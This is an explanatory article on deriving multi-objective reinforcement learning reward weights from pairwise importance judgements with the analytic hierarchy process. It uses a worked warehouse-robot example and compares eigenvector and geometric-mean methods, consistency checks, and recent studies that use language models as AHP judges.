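# Setting reinforcement learning rewards from pairwise judgements of metric importance

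## What problem do pairwise importance judgements solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a number, called a reward, after each one. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward. When the program has several goals, such as delivering parcels quickly, using little electricity and avoiding collisions with people, the rule has to give each goal a weight. Pairwise importance judgements are one way to set the weights. The designer compares the goals two at a time, judges which matters more and by how much, and computes the weights from these judgements. The technique, called the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), is about fifty years old and comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options that have several merits and drawbacks.

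### Agents, rewards and returns

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which the reward function supplies. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, define a policy as a function from states to actions; in many systems it gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Training does not aim at the largest immediate reward. It aims at the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

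G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received ten steps from now adds only about 3.5 to the return.

Reinforcement learning ranks policies by expected return, which is a single number, so any two policies can be compared. When a designer scores behaviour on several metrics, or measured quantities, the metrics alone don't give such a ranking. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. If one policy is safer and another is faster, neither is better overall until somebody decides how much speed a given gain in safety is worth.

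Some algorithms postpone the decision about how much each metric matters. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that learn the whole Pareto set, meaning all the policies that no other policy can beat on one metric without doing worse on another. Someone must still weigh the metrics against each other to choose which of those policies to run. Most designers weigh them at the start instead. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a practical reason for this, which is that every standard algorithm works once the metrics are combined into a single number. However, the designer must then commit to the weights before training begins.

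The commonest way to get the single number is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum. With metric scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A typical reward, from *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (2025), is a weighted sum of four criteria, with weights that sum to 1. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that using a weighted sum always reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward function. The learning algorithm receives only the total, so the weights have to contain everything the designer believes about the relative importance of the metrics.

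### Why it is hard to write the coefficients down

The first problem is that a coefficient's effect depends on the units of its metric. If a designer penalises a robot by 0.01 for each watt-hour of electricity, then switches the meter to joules without changing the coefficient, electricity becomes 3,600 times as important, and the mistake isn't visible in the coefficient itself. Metrics with different natural sizes also need very different coefficients to count equally. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags, the reward has eight terms. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that their default weights differ so widely in scale that setting them all equal does not work.

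Even with the units under control, a list of coefficients implies exchange rates that the designer may never have examined. With a reward of +1 for each parcel and −10 for each collision, a robot nets +1 for every eleven parcels and one collision, while a robot that stands still scores 0. Training will therefore favour the robot that collides, even though the collision penalty seems severe. The designer has in effect accepted a collision for any haul above ten parcels.

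Knox and colleagues ran this kind of test on published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared leaving the car parked with a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher. They also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured staying parked. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the nine came from a racing game, to which road standards do not apply. Coefficients were probably not the only cause, since most of the papers they surveyed also rewarded the agent for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Still, it is hard to believe that any of the designers would have accepted such a crash rate if asked directly.

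In practice, designers usually set rewards by trial and error. All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a linear reward and changed its weights or terms until the agent behaved acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. For underwater vehicles, *A selected review on reinforcement learning based control for autonomous underwater vehicles* (2019) reports that designers usually choose weights empirically, by relative importance, and that a small change in the weights can greatly alter the policy. For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no intuitive guidelines for balancing objectives.

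Tuning reward weights by trial and error is slow and does not reliably produce good weights. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight reward weights in Lunar Lander to match an expert's preferences between recorded landings. Five of them saw only each landing's return under their weights, and they changed the weights 50 times on average. Agents trained with the resulting weights landed on the pad in 20% of runs, with a standard error as large as the mean, which is about what one success and four failures would produce. The other six practitioners also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs, but these practitioners still needed 44 adjustments.

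Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a much smaller problem, a grid on which an agent must eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward had only four numbers. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy departed from the task, and 68% fitted the reward to their own learning algorithm or its settings, so it worked less well with others. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to experts who treated a reward as a grade for each situation, when the algorithm adds the grades up over time. Better weights would not correct that misunderstanding, but they might help with the overfitting, because a designer who chooses weights before any agent exists cannot tune them to one.

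Language models have recently taken over much of the work of designing rewards. They write a reward as computer code, train an agent on it, read the results and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that their rewards typically far surpass those that people write. It also notes that most of these rewards are weighted sums, and that the later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. This automation makes it easier to search for a reward, but many of the methods use a benchmark score to guide the search. If that score combines safety, speed and electricity use, someone must already have decided how much weight each one gets.

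### The alternative in four steps

Instead of writing coefficients, the designer answers questions about relative importance and derives the coefficients from the answers:

1. Compare. For every pair of metrics, say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9.
2. Check. Test whether the answers agree with one another.
3. Compute weights. Turn the table of answers into one number between 0 and 1 for each metric, so that the numbers sum to 1.
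4. Build the reward. Bring the metrics to a common range, multiply each by its weight and add.

Comparing every pair of n metrics takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, so four metrics need six and Lunar Lander's eight terms would need 28. Making 28 judgements is not obviously less work than making 44 adjustments, but the judgements come before any training, and another person can read them and object.

A warehouse robot will serve as the example throughout. Its designer scores it on safety (S), how well it keeps clear of people and shelves; throughput (T), the parcels it delivers per hour; energy (E), how little charge it uses; and smoothness (M), the absence of abrupt starts, stops and turns. On all four a higher score is better. After some thought the designer gives these six judgements:

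| Judgement | In words |
|---|---|
| S/T = 2 | Safety matters twice as much as throughput. |
| S/E = 4 | Safety matters four times as much as energy. |
| S/M = 8 | Safety matters eight times as much as smoothness. |
| T/E = 2 | Throughput matters twice as much as energy. |
| T/M = 4 | Throughput matters four times as much as smoothness. |
| E/M = 2 | Energy matters twice as much as smoothness. |

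A designer could set the weights without comparing every pair of metrics. If safety counts twice as much as throughput, and throughput twice as much as energy, then safety must count four times as much as energy. Asking the designer to compare safety with energy anyway provides a check on consistency, because a careless designer might answer seven instead of four.

Importance judgements can make weights express what the designer means, but they do not guarantee that an agent will follow those weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used rewards weighted 3:1:1 to try to push language models towards a chosen aspect of quality in the process models they produced. Llama did not respond to the weighting, and Qwen responded only partly. The quality trade-off kept the same direction even where the weights favoured the opposite one.

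### Comparing metrics and comparing behaviours

A pairwise importance judgement compares two metrics, as in "safety matters twice as much as throughput". It carries different information from a judgement that compares two behaviours, such as "this run was better than that one", though the two are easy to confuse because both are pairwise comparisons and both can yield weights.

Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. In run A the robot gets 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for throughput. In run B it gets 0.7 and 0.8, and the two runs are equal in energy and smoothness. A designer who watches both and prefers A has accepted that

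0.9w_S + 0.5w_T > 0.7w_S + 0.8w_T

which simplifies to w_S/w_T > 1.5. The preference fits a ratio of 2, and it fits a ratio of 5 just as well. The judgement S/T = 2, by contrast, fixes the ratio with one answer. Methods that rely on behaviours therefore have to ask repeatedly and choose their questions well. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, invent pairs of hypothetical outcomes so that each answer rules out a large share of the weights still in play.

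A judgement about behaviours is easier to understand, however, because the person sees two concrete outcomes and picks one. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it difficult to score behaviour in a way that fits utility theory, while saying which of two drives was better is sometimes easy. Saying that one metric matters "twice as much" as another is more abstract, and the answer depends on the amounts being compared. A step from 0 to 1 in safety could mean going from one collision a day to none, or from one collision a year to none, and hardly anyone would give both the same importance. A judgement about metrics has a definite meaning only once the designer has set the range of each metric.

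The designer can also check the two kinds of judgement against each other. The ratio of 2 implies that run A is better than run B. If the designer watches the recordings and prefers B, then either the ratio or the preference needs to be reconsidered, or the metrics omit something that mattered in the recordings.

### Where the method comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to build a scale from comparisons when observers can only say which of two things has more of some quality, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Thurstone assumed that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next, and calculated the distance between two samples from how often observers prefer one to the other. In the simplest version the distance is √2 times x, where x is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the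 proportion of observers' judgements favouring that sample. If observers prefer sample A to sample B 84% of the time, x is about 1, and A lies about 1.4 units above B, where one unit is the spread of impressions of a single sample. Thurstone also applied paired comparison to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, which scales the seriousness of crimes as several hundred students judged it and concedes that their judgement might be quite wrong by an objective standard.

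Thurstone's scale does not suit reward weights very well. It needs many judgements of each pair, and its zero point is arbitrary, so it cannot show that one metric matters twice as much as another, which is the kind of ratio a weighted sum needs. The mathematician Thomas Saaty asked people for these ratios directly. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) sets out the mathematics in full and proposes asking, for each pair, which item has more of a given property and how strongly more. One person who answers each question once is enough. Taking only two items at a time helps people concentrate, and *How to Make a Decision* (Saaty) advises comparing them on a single property and ignoring everything else. In the preface to *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1980), Saaty traces the method to work on contingency planning for the US Department of Defense in 1971,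 followed by studies of electricity rationing among industries in 1972 and transport in Sudan in 1973. The scale for turning judgements into numbers dates from the summer of 1972 in Cairo, where Saaty was analysing the effects of Egypt's stand-off with Israel. Applications to reinforcement learning came much later and include a patent application by the telecommunications company Ericsson.

Saaty tested the method on quantities with known answers. In one test, a person compared six cities two at a time, judging how much farther one was from Philadelphia than the other. The resulting weights gave Tokyo 0.397 of the total distance, against a true share of 0.361, and Chicago 0.033 against 0.032. Montreal, the nearest city, got 0.027 against 0.019, a large proportional error. The results are good for such a rough method, but distance is a favourable case because the person was estimating something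 with a true value. The robot's designer has no equivalent measurement to show whether safety matters twice as much as throughput. Saaty gave a related warning that a set of judgements can be highly consistent and still correspond poorly to reality.

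## How are judgements collected and turned into weights?

The designer of the warehouse robot gave six judgements as numbers. The AHP also accepts answers in words. Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, count this among the main reasons for its popularity. A fixed scale translates each phrase into a number, the numbers go into a table, and a short calculation turns the table into weights.

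### The 1 to 9 scale

Saaty's scale attaches these phrases to the numbers:

| Number | Metric i compared with metric j |
|---|---|
| 1 | equally important |
| 3 | moderately more important |
| 5 | strongly more important |
| 7 | very strongly more important |
| 9 | extremely more important |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | between the two neighbouring phrases |

Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, also allow decimals such as 2.3.

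The opposite comparison needs no separate answer. If safety matters four times as much as energy, then energy matters a quarter as much as safety, so the entry for j against i is always 1 divided by the entry for i against j. Each metric compared with itself gets a 1. The robot's six judgements therefore fill all sixteen cells of its comparison matrix:

| | S | T | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (S) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
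| Throughput (T) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Energy (E) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Smoothness (M) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The symbol a_ij stands for the entry in row i and column j, so a_ST is 2 and a_TS is 1/2.

In the full AHP, the person then compares the options, such as several candidate cars, on each criterion. A reward designer can skip this stage because the options are policies, and the learning algorithm searches through them.

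### Do the phrases mean these numbers?

Converting phrases to numbers is the weakest part of the scale. Suppose a designer has only two metrics and calls one moderately more important. The scale turns this into a 3, which gives that metric 75% of the total weight. If the designer had roughly a 60:40 split in mind, the right number would have been 1.5, which has no phrase on the scale.

Sources also differ on which phrase goes with which number. Wang and Rangaiah use "moderate" for 3, whereas Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, use "weak" for 3, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick note that Saaty's later books use "weak" for 2. A designer who answers "weakly more important" could therefore give the same metric a weight of 75% or 67%, depending on which table the questionnaire uses.

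The same phrases can fit different sets of ratios, as an example from Bana e Costa and Vansnick shows. A person compares five items in words, which takes ten answers. They found weights for which a stronger phrase always corresponds to a larger ratio: "moderate" to about 2, "strong" to about 3, "very strong" to about 6, and "extreme" to about 14 and 19. The person's words fit these ratios at least as well as they fit 3, 5, 7 and 9. Answering in numbers avoids having to translate phrases into ratios, but still requires fixing each metric's range first.

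The upper limit of 9 causes another problem. Suppose a designer judges throughput 3 times as important as energy, and energy 5 times as important as smoothness. Throughput should then be 15 times as important as smoothness, but the largest available answer is 9. Although the designer has made no mistake, the matrix is inconsistent, meaning that a_ij times a_jk does not equal a_ik for at least one set of three metrics. Garinei, Piccioni and colleagues (2021) call this a major drawback in *R&D Evaluation Methodology Based on Group-AHP with Uncertainty*. They mention a curved scale on which products never leave the permitted range, but say Saaty's scale remains the most widely used.

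The robot's judgements only just fit the scale, since their largest ratio is 8. If the designer added a fifth metric, quietness, half as important as smoothness, safety would have to count 16 times as much as quietness. Entering 9, the scale's maximum, would still give safety 12.7 times the weight of quietness under the geometric-mean method described below, because the nine other answers are all consistent with a ratio of 16.

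### Asking fewer questions

The robot's four metrics need 6 judgements, but ten metrics would need 45. Few people will answer 45 questions with equal care, so longer lists usually need a shortcut.

A hierarchy reduces the number of judgements needed. The designer sorts the metrics into groups, compares the groups with each other, and then compares metrics only within their own group. Ten metrics in groups of three, three and four need 3 judgements between groups and 3 + 3 + 6 within them, or 15 in total. A metric's final weight is its group's weight times its weight within the group. If the comfort group has a weight of 0.2 and smoothness has a weight of 0.5 within it, smoothness has a final weight of 0.1. Garinei and colleagues arranged their indicators of research performance this way, under four headings, including finance and internal business.

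The saving has two drawbacks. Nobody compares smoothness directly with a metric from another group, so the answers can't be used to detect an error in their relative weight. The judgements between groups are also more abstract than the rest, and each affects several metrics at once. However, a hierarchy protects against a common mistake. A designer who splits safety into six metrics and compares each with energy may greatly increase the total weight of safety without intending to. With a hierarchy, the six metrics share the weight that safety had before the split.

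The best-worst method shortens the questionnaire differently. *A Linear α-cut intervals based Parsimonious Fuzzy Best-Worst Method* (Sharma and Kumar, 2026) explains that the person names the most and least important metrics, then compares those two with each other and with every other metric. This takes 2n − 3 judgements for n metrics, or 5 for four metrics and 17 for ten. The robot's designer would name safety as most important and smoothness as least important, then answer every question in the original list except T/E. The method then looks for weights that make the largest gap between a weight ratio and the corresponding answer as small as possible. For the robot, all the gaps can be zero, and the weights are the same as those from the full list.

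Shorter questionnaires contain fewer cross-checks. Ten metrics form 120 sets of three whose judgements could contradict each other, and the best-worst questionnaire covers only 8 of them. However, its format makes the designer less likely to reverse a comparison by mistake. Once the designer has named smoothness as the least important metric, for example, the designer only has to judge how much more throughput matters.

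For very long lists, Sharma and Kumar describe a version in which the person first rates every item roughly, then carefully compares a few reference items. The method interpolates the rest. They used it to help a paint manufacturer choose among 20 warehouse sites in Gujarat, with 20 ratings and 35 comparisons instead of the usual 185. Rewards rarely have 20 terms, so most designers won't need it.

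### Combining several people's answers

When a team wants the weights to express more than one person's view, the standard rule is to combine the answers cell by cell with a geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the k answers. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) states this rule in passing.

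Suppose the robot's designer judges S/T to be 2 and the warehouse's safety officer judges it to be 8. The geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4. Their entries for T/S are 1/2 and 1/8, whose geometric mean is 1/4, so the combined matrix still obeys the reciprocal rule. Ordinary averages would break the rule, because they give 5 for S/T but about 0.31 for T/S, which corresponds to an S/T of 3.2. If every person's matrix is consistent, the matrix of geometric means is too.

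The rule's result does not show whether people disagree. If one person answers 4 and another 1/4, the result is 1, the same as if both had found the metrics equally important. A reward based on that result would reflect a compromise that neither person holds. It therefore makes sense to look at the separate answers first, or to have people settle each answer by discussion, as Han and colleagues did with pairs of law students.

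### From the matrix to the weights

The weights should reproduce the judgements as ratios, so that a_ij = w_i/w_j. If the matrix is consistent, such weights exist, and any column gives them after rescaling. For the robot, the first column is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and dividing each entry by the column's sum of 15/8 gives 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Real answers are rarely consistent, and then the columns give somewhat different weights. Two main methods find a compromise between them.

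Saaty's own method starts from a property of consistent matrices. Multiply each entry in row i by the weight of the metric it refers to, and add up. Since a_ij times w_j is w_i for every j, the total is n times w_i. In the throughput row, for example,

½ × 8/15 + 1 × 4/15 + 2 × 2/15 + 4 × 1/15 = 16/15

which is four times throughput's weight of 4/15. Writing A for the matrix and w for the list of weights, this is Aw = nw. A list of numbers that a matrix only multiplies by a constant is an eigenvector of that matrix, and the constant is its eigenvalue. For inconsistent answers Saaty kept the same form of equation:

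Aw = λ_max w

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The method works because, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem that Garinei and colleagues give, a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one such eigenvalue. Its eigenvector has only positive entries, and dividing them by their sum gives the weights. The eigenvalue is never smaller than n and equals n only when the matrix is consistent, so the difference between them can measure inconsistency. To find w, a computer can start from equal weights, multiply by A, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

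The alternative, which is simpler to calculate, is to multiply the entries in each row, take the n-th root of the product, and rescale the results. The safety row gives 1 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, whose fourth root is 2.83. The other rows give 1.41, 0.71 and 0.35. Dividing each root by the sum of all four gives 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 again.

This method rests on a statistical argument. Suppose each judgement is the true ratio times a random error, a_ij = (w_i/w_j)ε_ij. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and one can then choose the weights that minimise the total squared error,

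Σ (log a_ij − log w_i + log w_j)²

With logarithms, answering 8 when the true ratio is 4 counts as the same size of error as answering 2. If the logarithms of the weights must sum to zero, the minimum is where log w_i equals the average of the logarithms in row i. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so each weight w_i is the geometric mean of row i.

The two methods can give different weights only when the judgements are inconsistent and there are at least four metrics. In a three-metric example from Wang and Rangaiah, the judgements are 3, 5 and 4, where consistency would have required 12 instead of 5. Both methods still give weights of 0.627, 0.280 and 0.094.

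### One judgement entered backwards

Suppose the robot's designer wants to record that throughput matters four times as much as smoothness but enters T/M as 1/4. The matrix now has a 4 in the smoothness row where there should be a 1/4, and the other five judgements are unchanged. The table gives the resulting weights and those from two variants of the calculation.

| | Safety | Throughput | Energy | Smoothness |
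|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended judgements | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| T/M reversed, geometric means | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| T/M reversed, eigenvector | 0.545 | 0.144 | 0.136 | 0.174 |
| T/M reversed, eigenvector with questions turned round | 0.595 | 0.116 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| T/M reversed, averaged columns | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.128 | 0.189 |

Both main methods cut the weight on throughput to nearly half of what the designer intended and more than double the weight on smoothness. The geometric means give the three less important metrics exactly equal weights. The eigenvector gives smoothness more weight than throughput, so an agent trained with those weights would give up more parcels for gentler turns than the designer intended.

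The exact tie has a simple explanation. Under the geometric-mean method, the ratio of two weights is itself a geometric mean of all the evidence about that pair. The direct judgement counts twice, and each indirect route through another metric counts once. For throughput against smoothness, the direct judgement is 1/4. The route through safety gives ½ × 8 = 4, and the route through energy gives 2 × 2 = 4. The result is

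w_T/w_M = (¼ × ¼ × 4 × 4)^(1/4) = 1

With four metrics, the mistaken entry has as much influence on this ratio as all the correct entries combined. More metrics would dilute its influence, which is an advantage of the long questionnaire over the short ones. In an otherwise consistent matrix of ten metrics, the same mistake would reduce a true ratio of 4 to about 2.3.

The eigenvector method is more sensitive to large entries than to small ones because it adds entries, whereas the geometric mean multiplies them. Compared with a neutral entry of 1, a 4 raises a sum by 3, while a 1/4 lowers it by only 0.75. In the smoothness row, the mistaken 4 supplies about 65% of the total. For the same reason, the eigenvector weights depend on whether the designer is asked how much more or how much less important each metric is. Garinei and colleagues describe this asymmetry, which affects inconsistent matrices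 with more than three metrics, and prefer geometric means because they give the same weights either way. If the designer had expressed the same opinions by saying how much *less* important each metric was, the eigenvector method would have produced the fourth row of the table, in which energy moves from last place to second.

The last row comes from a shortcut that Wang and Rangaiah say many applications use in place of the eigenvector. It rescales each column to sum to 1, then averages each row. The shortcut is a poor substitute for a matrix this inconsistent, and it gives smoothness even more weight than the eigenvector does.

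Geometric means are simpler, don't depend on the direction of the question, and avoid the reversal here. However, the metrics' weights differ from the intended ones by a total of about 0.25 with either method, so the slip affects the weights far more than the choice of method does.

### Must the weights keep the order of the judgements?

Ishizaka and Lusti, in *How to derive priorities in AHP*, speak of a heated discussion about the best way to derive weights. Bana e Costa and Vansnick's contribution to it is an objection that at first seems to concern only the eigenvector. They propose a condition of order preservation, which has two parts:

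1. If the person judges metric i more important than metric j, then w_i should be larger than w_j.
2. If the person judges that i exceeds j by more than k exceeds l, then w_i/w_j should be larger than w_k/w_l.

They accept that no weights can meet this condition for some sets of answers, but they object that the eigenvector can break it even when other weights would satisfy it. In their example with five items, the person says that item 1 strongly dominates item 4 (a 5) and that item 4 very strongly dominates item 5 (a 7). The eigenvector's weights give ratios of 4.22 and 3.74, so the weaker judgement gets the larger ratio. The same happens in an example with numerical answers, where judgements of 5 and 4 become ratios of 3.39 and 3.83. Both sets of answers are consistent enough to pass the AHP's usual test, so the method would not prompt the person to reconsider.

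Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replied in the same year that the condition considers only direct judgements and ignores what the other answers imply. For item 4 against item 5, the direct answer is 7, but the indirect answers through the other three items are 1.8, 2.25 and 4. For item 1 against item 4, the direct answer is 5 and the indirect ones are 8, 6 and 1.3. Compared with the indirect answers, the 7 looks like an overstatement, and an average should reduce it. Korhonen also computed the weights by least squares on logarithms, which is the geometric-mean method, and got ratios of 4.34 and 3.80, which break the condition in the same place.

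Bana e Costa and Vansnick had said that their criticism applies to any method that does not build the condition in, and *Notes on discrepancy in the pairwise comparisons method* (2013) also treats the condition as a natural demand on every method. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer geometric means. Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, compared the eigenvector and the geometric mean by simulation. They drew random weights for three to nine items, built the matching consistent matrix, and multiplied or divided each judgement by a random factor of up to 4, using up to about a million matrices in total. For four items and mild inconsistency, the eigenvector kept the order of 90.4% of direct preferences and the geometric mean 90.6%. With stronger inconsistency, the figures were 85.9% and 86.3%. The geometric mean always did at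 least as well as the eigenvector, but its lead was always less than one percentage point.

Mazurek and Kułakowski use a theorem that guarantees, under either method, that some judgements keep their direction in the weights. It covers any judgement larger than the largest factor by which a direct judgement differs from the product of two judgements that bypass it. A consistent matrix has a factor of 1, and *When is the condition of order preservation met?* (2018) proves that both parts of the condition always hold in that case. The robot's faulty matrix has a factor of 16, because T/M is 1/4 and the bypass gives 4. The scale ends at 9, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the direction of any judgement in that matrix.

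The faulty matrix is one of the impossible cases. The designer has now put throughput above energy, energy above smoothness, and smoothness above throughput, and no weights can satisfy all three judgements. The eigenvector violates only the judgement that energy matters more than smoothness. It places smoothness above throughput because the method takes the designer's entry at face value. Bana e Costa and Vansnick would not compute weights here until they had talked to the designer, which is clearly the best advice for this case.

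How much the condition should count in general depends on what the weights are for. In one of Saaty's own tests, a person compared the national products of seven countries. The resulting weights break the condition five times but are still remarkably close to the true shares, as Bana e Costa and Vansnick acknowledge. Overruling some of the person's answers is reasonable if it brings the weights closer to a true value, but importance has no true value outside the designer's own view. Korhonen's reply still applies, because the designer's view also includes the other answers. Keeping the order also has a drawback, since the order-preserving weights that Bana e Costa and Vansnick offer for the five items are farther from eight of the ten direct answers than the eigenvector's weights are.

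A reward designer can sensibly use the condition as a prompt to recheck the judgements. After computing the weights by either method, the designer can list their ratios next to the original judgements. In the faulty example, the intended S/T of 2 has become about 4, and S/M has fallen from 8 to between 3 and 4. Either change should be enough reason to return to the questionnaire.

### Language models as judges of importance

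In 2026, several studies tried to complete the questionnaire without a person. The three described below used the resulting weights to judge texts or answer questions, and none of them trained a reinforcement learning agent. Their tasks are still related to setting rewards, because the weights also combine several scores into one.

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge other models' answers. Its test set, JudgeBench, contains 620 pairs of similar answers to questions in mathematics, programming, law and other subjects, with a reliable label for the better answer in each pair. The judging model compares criteria two at a time on the 1 to 9 scale and states its confidence in each comparison. If the consistency ratio, which measures how far the comparisons contradict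 each other, exceeds 0.15, a program adjusts the worst entries. If that fails, the model makes the comparisons again. The eigenvector then gives the weights.

He and colleagues also tried a "fuzzy" version, in which each answer becomes a range. A 5 might become 4–6, and a stated confidence of 0.5 would narrow the range to 4.5–5.5. The method computes geometric means for the bottom, middle and top of the ranges, and averages the three at the end.

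The strongest judges gained the least from AHP. With scores from 1 to 10, the model gpt-oss-20b picked the better answer in 69.8% of pairs when it scored the answers directly, and in 75.4% with fuzzy AHP. Qwen3.5-35b reached 87.4% by direct scoring, and both versions of AHP did worse. Qwen3.5-9b reached 82.7% by direct scoring, 81.4% with ordinary AHP and 83.6% with fuzzy AHP. With 620 pairs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Combining direct scores with AHP scores mostly gave the best results, and raised gpt-oss-20b to 77.6%.

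It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the importance judgements, because He and colleagues compared AHP with a single overall score and did not report results for the same criteria weighted equally. The weaker models may have gained just from considering the criteria one by one. He and colleagues leave using such scores to train reward models to future work.

Han and colleagues had language models carry out the entire AHP, from choosing the criteria to making the decision, on legal questions such as whether a judge's conduct was ethical. For comparison, they first had ten pairs of law students, trained by an expert, choose criteria and fill in comparison matrices for two sets of questions per pair. They had to discard 12 of the 20 resulting annotations because the criteria were invalid or the judgements too inconsistent. Since this happened with trained people working in pairs, a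 busy engineer's answers to such a questionnaire may also be unusable.

The models' results varied widely. On the 60 remaining questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3% correctly without AHP, 78.3% with a single instruction to follow the method, and 81.7% when a coordinating program divided the work among several copies. When Han and colleagues divided the work by hand, its accuracy fell to 61.7%. Llama 3 fell from 68.3% to 53.3% with the single instruction. The best improvement was only five questions, and all four models in the study were small and well behind current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how a strong model would perform today. The weights may also be wrong. For the version that divides the work, Han and colleagues print a formula that rescales the rows of the matrix instead of the columns, which would give the least important criterion the largest weight. This may be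 a misprint, but if the program follows the formula, the gain to 81.7% cannot have come from sound weights.

Bang and colleagues removed the judgement of importance altogether and filled the matrix from data. In their main experiment they wanted to predict which software reviews on Amazon readers would find helpful. A small language model scored reviews from 1 to 5 on criteria such as expertise and specificity, and the length of the review served as a further criterion. They then compared reviews that had received many helpful votes with reviews that had received few. For each criterion they computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups' scores, which is 0 if the scores are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap. A criterion with distance d_i that separates the groups at least as well as one with distance d_j gets the entry

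a_ij = 1 + 8(d_i − d_j)

so a difference of 0.25 becomes a 3 and the largest possible difference becomes a 9. The eigenvector gives the weights, and criteria on which the unhelpful reviews score higher get a minus sign.

The resulting weights look reasonable, at 0.47 for length, 0.18 for specificity and 0.17 for expertise. An ordinary regression on the same scores gave length a weight of 0.79 and expertise and specificity negative weights. On 2,561 new reviews, the AHP score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with helpful votes, against 0.41 for a small neural network and 0.38 for the regression. The regression had a slightly higher linear correlation, at 0.22 against 0.19 for the AHP score.

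Bang and colleagues also report that the matrices were very consistent, with a consistency ratio that never exceeded 0.04 in 300 samples. This is weak evidence of anything, because the formula computes every entry from one number per criterion, so the criteria can never form a cycle like the one in the robot's faulty matrix. The formula also introduces a little inconsistency. Two steps of 0.25 give entries of 3 each, so a consistent matrix would have 9 for the combined step of 0.5, but the formula gives 5.

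A more serious problem for reward design is that these weights measure how well a criterion predicts an outcome, not how much anyone cares about it. Suppose the robot's designer sorted recorded runs into successes and failures and applied Bang and colleagues' formula. If the robot had not come near a person in any of those runs, the safety scores would be alike in both groups, and safety would get the smallest weight.

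## How can inconsistent judgements be detected?

The warehouse robot's designer gave more judgements than the weights require, so a wrong judgement, such as the reversed one of throughput against smoothness (T/M), usually contradicts some of the right ones. The AHP's consistency ratio measures the contradiction as a single number. To find the wrong judgement, the designer has to examine the judgements in groups of three.

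### Cycles and sizes that do not multiply out

Judgements can contradict one another in direction or in size. The reversed T/M judgement puts throughput, energy and smoothness in a cycle, in which each metric is judged more important than the next and the last more important than the first. The answers about safety, smoothness and throughput agree on an order, with safety first and throughput last, but their sizes are inconsistent. The designer judged safety 8 times as important as smoothness and smoothness 4 times as important as throughput, which implies a ratio of 32 between safety and throughput, but gave that ratio as 2.

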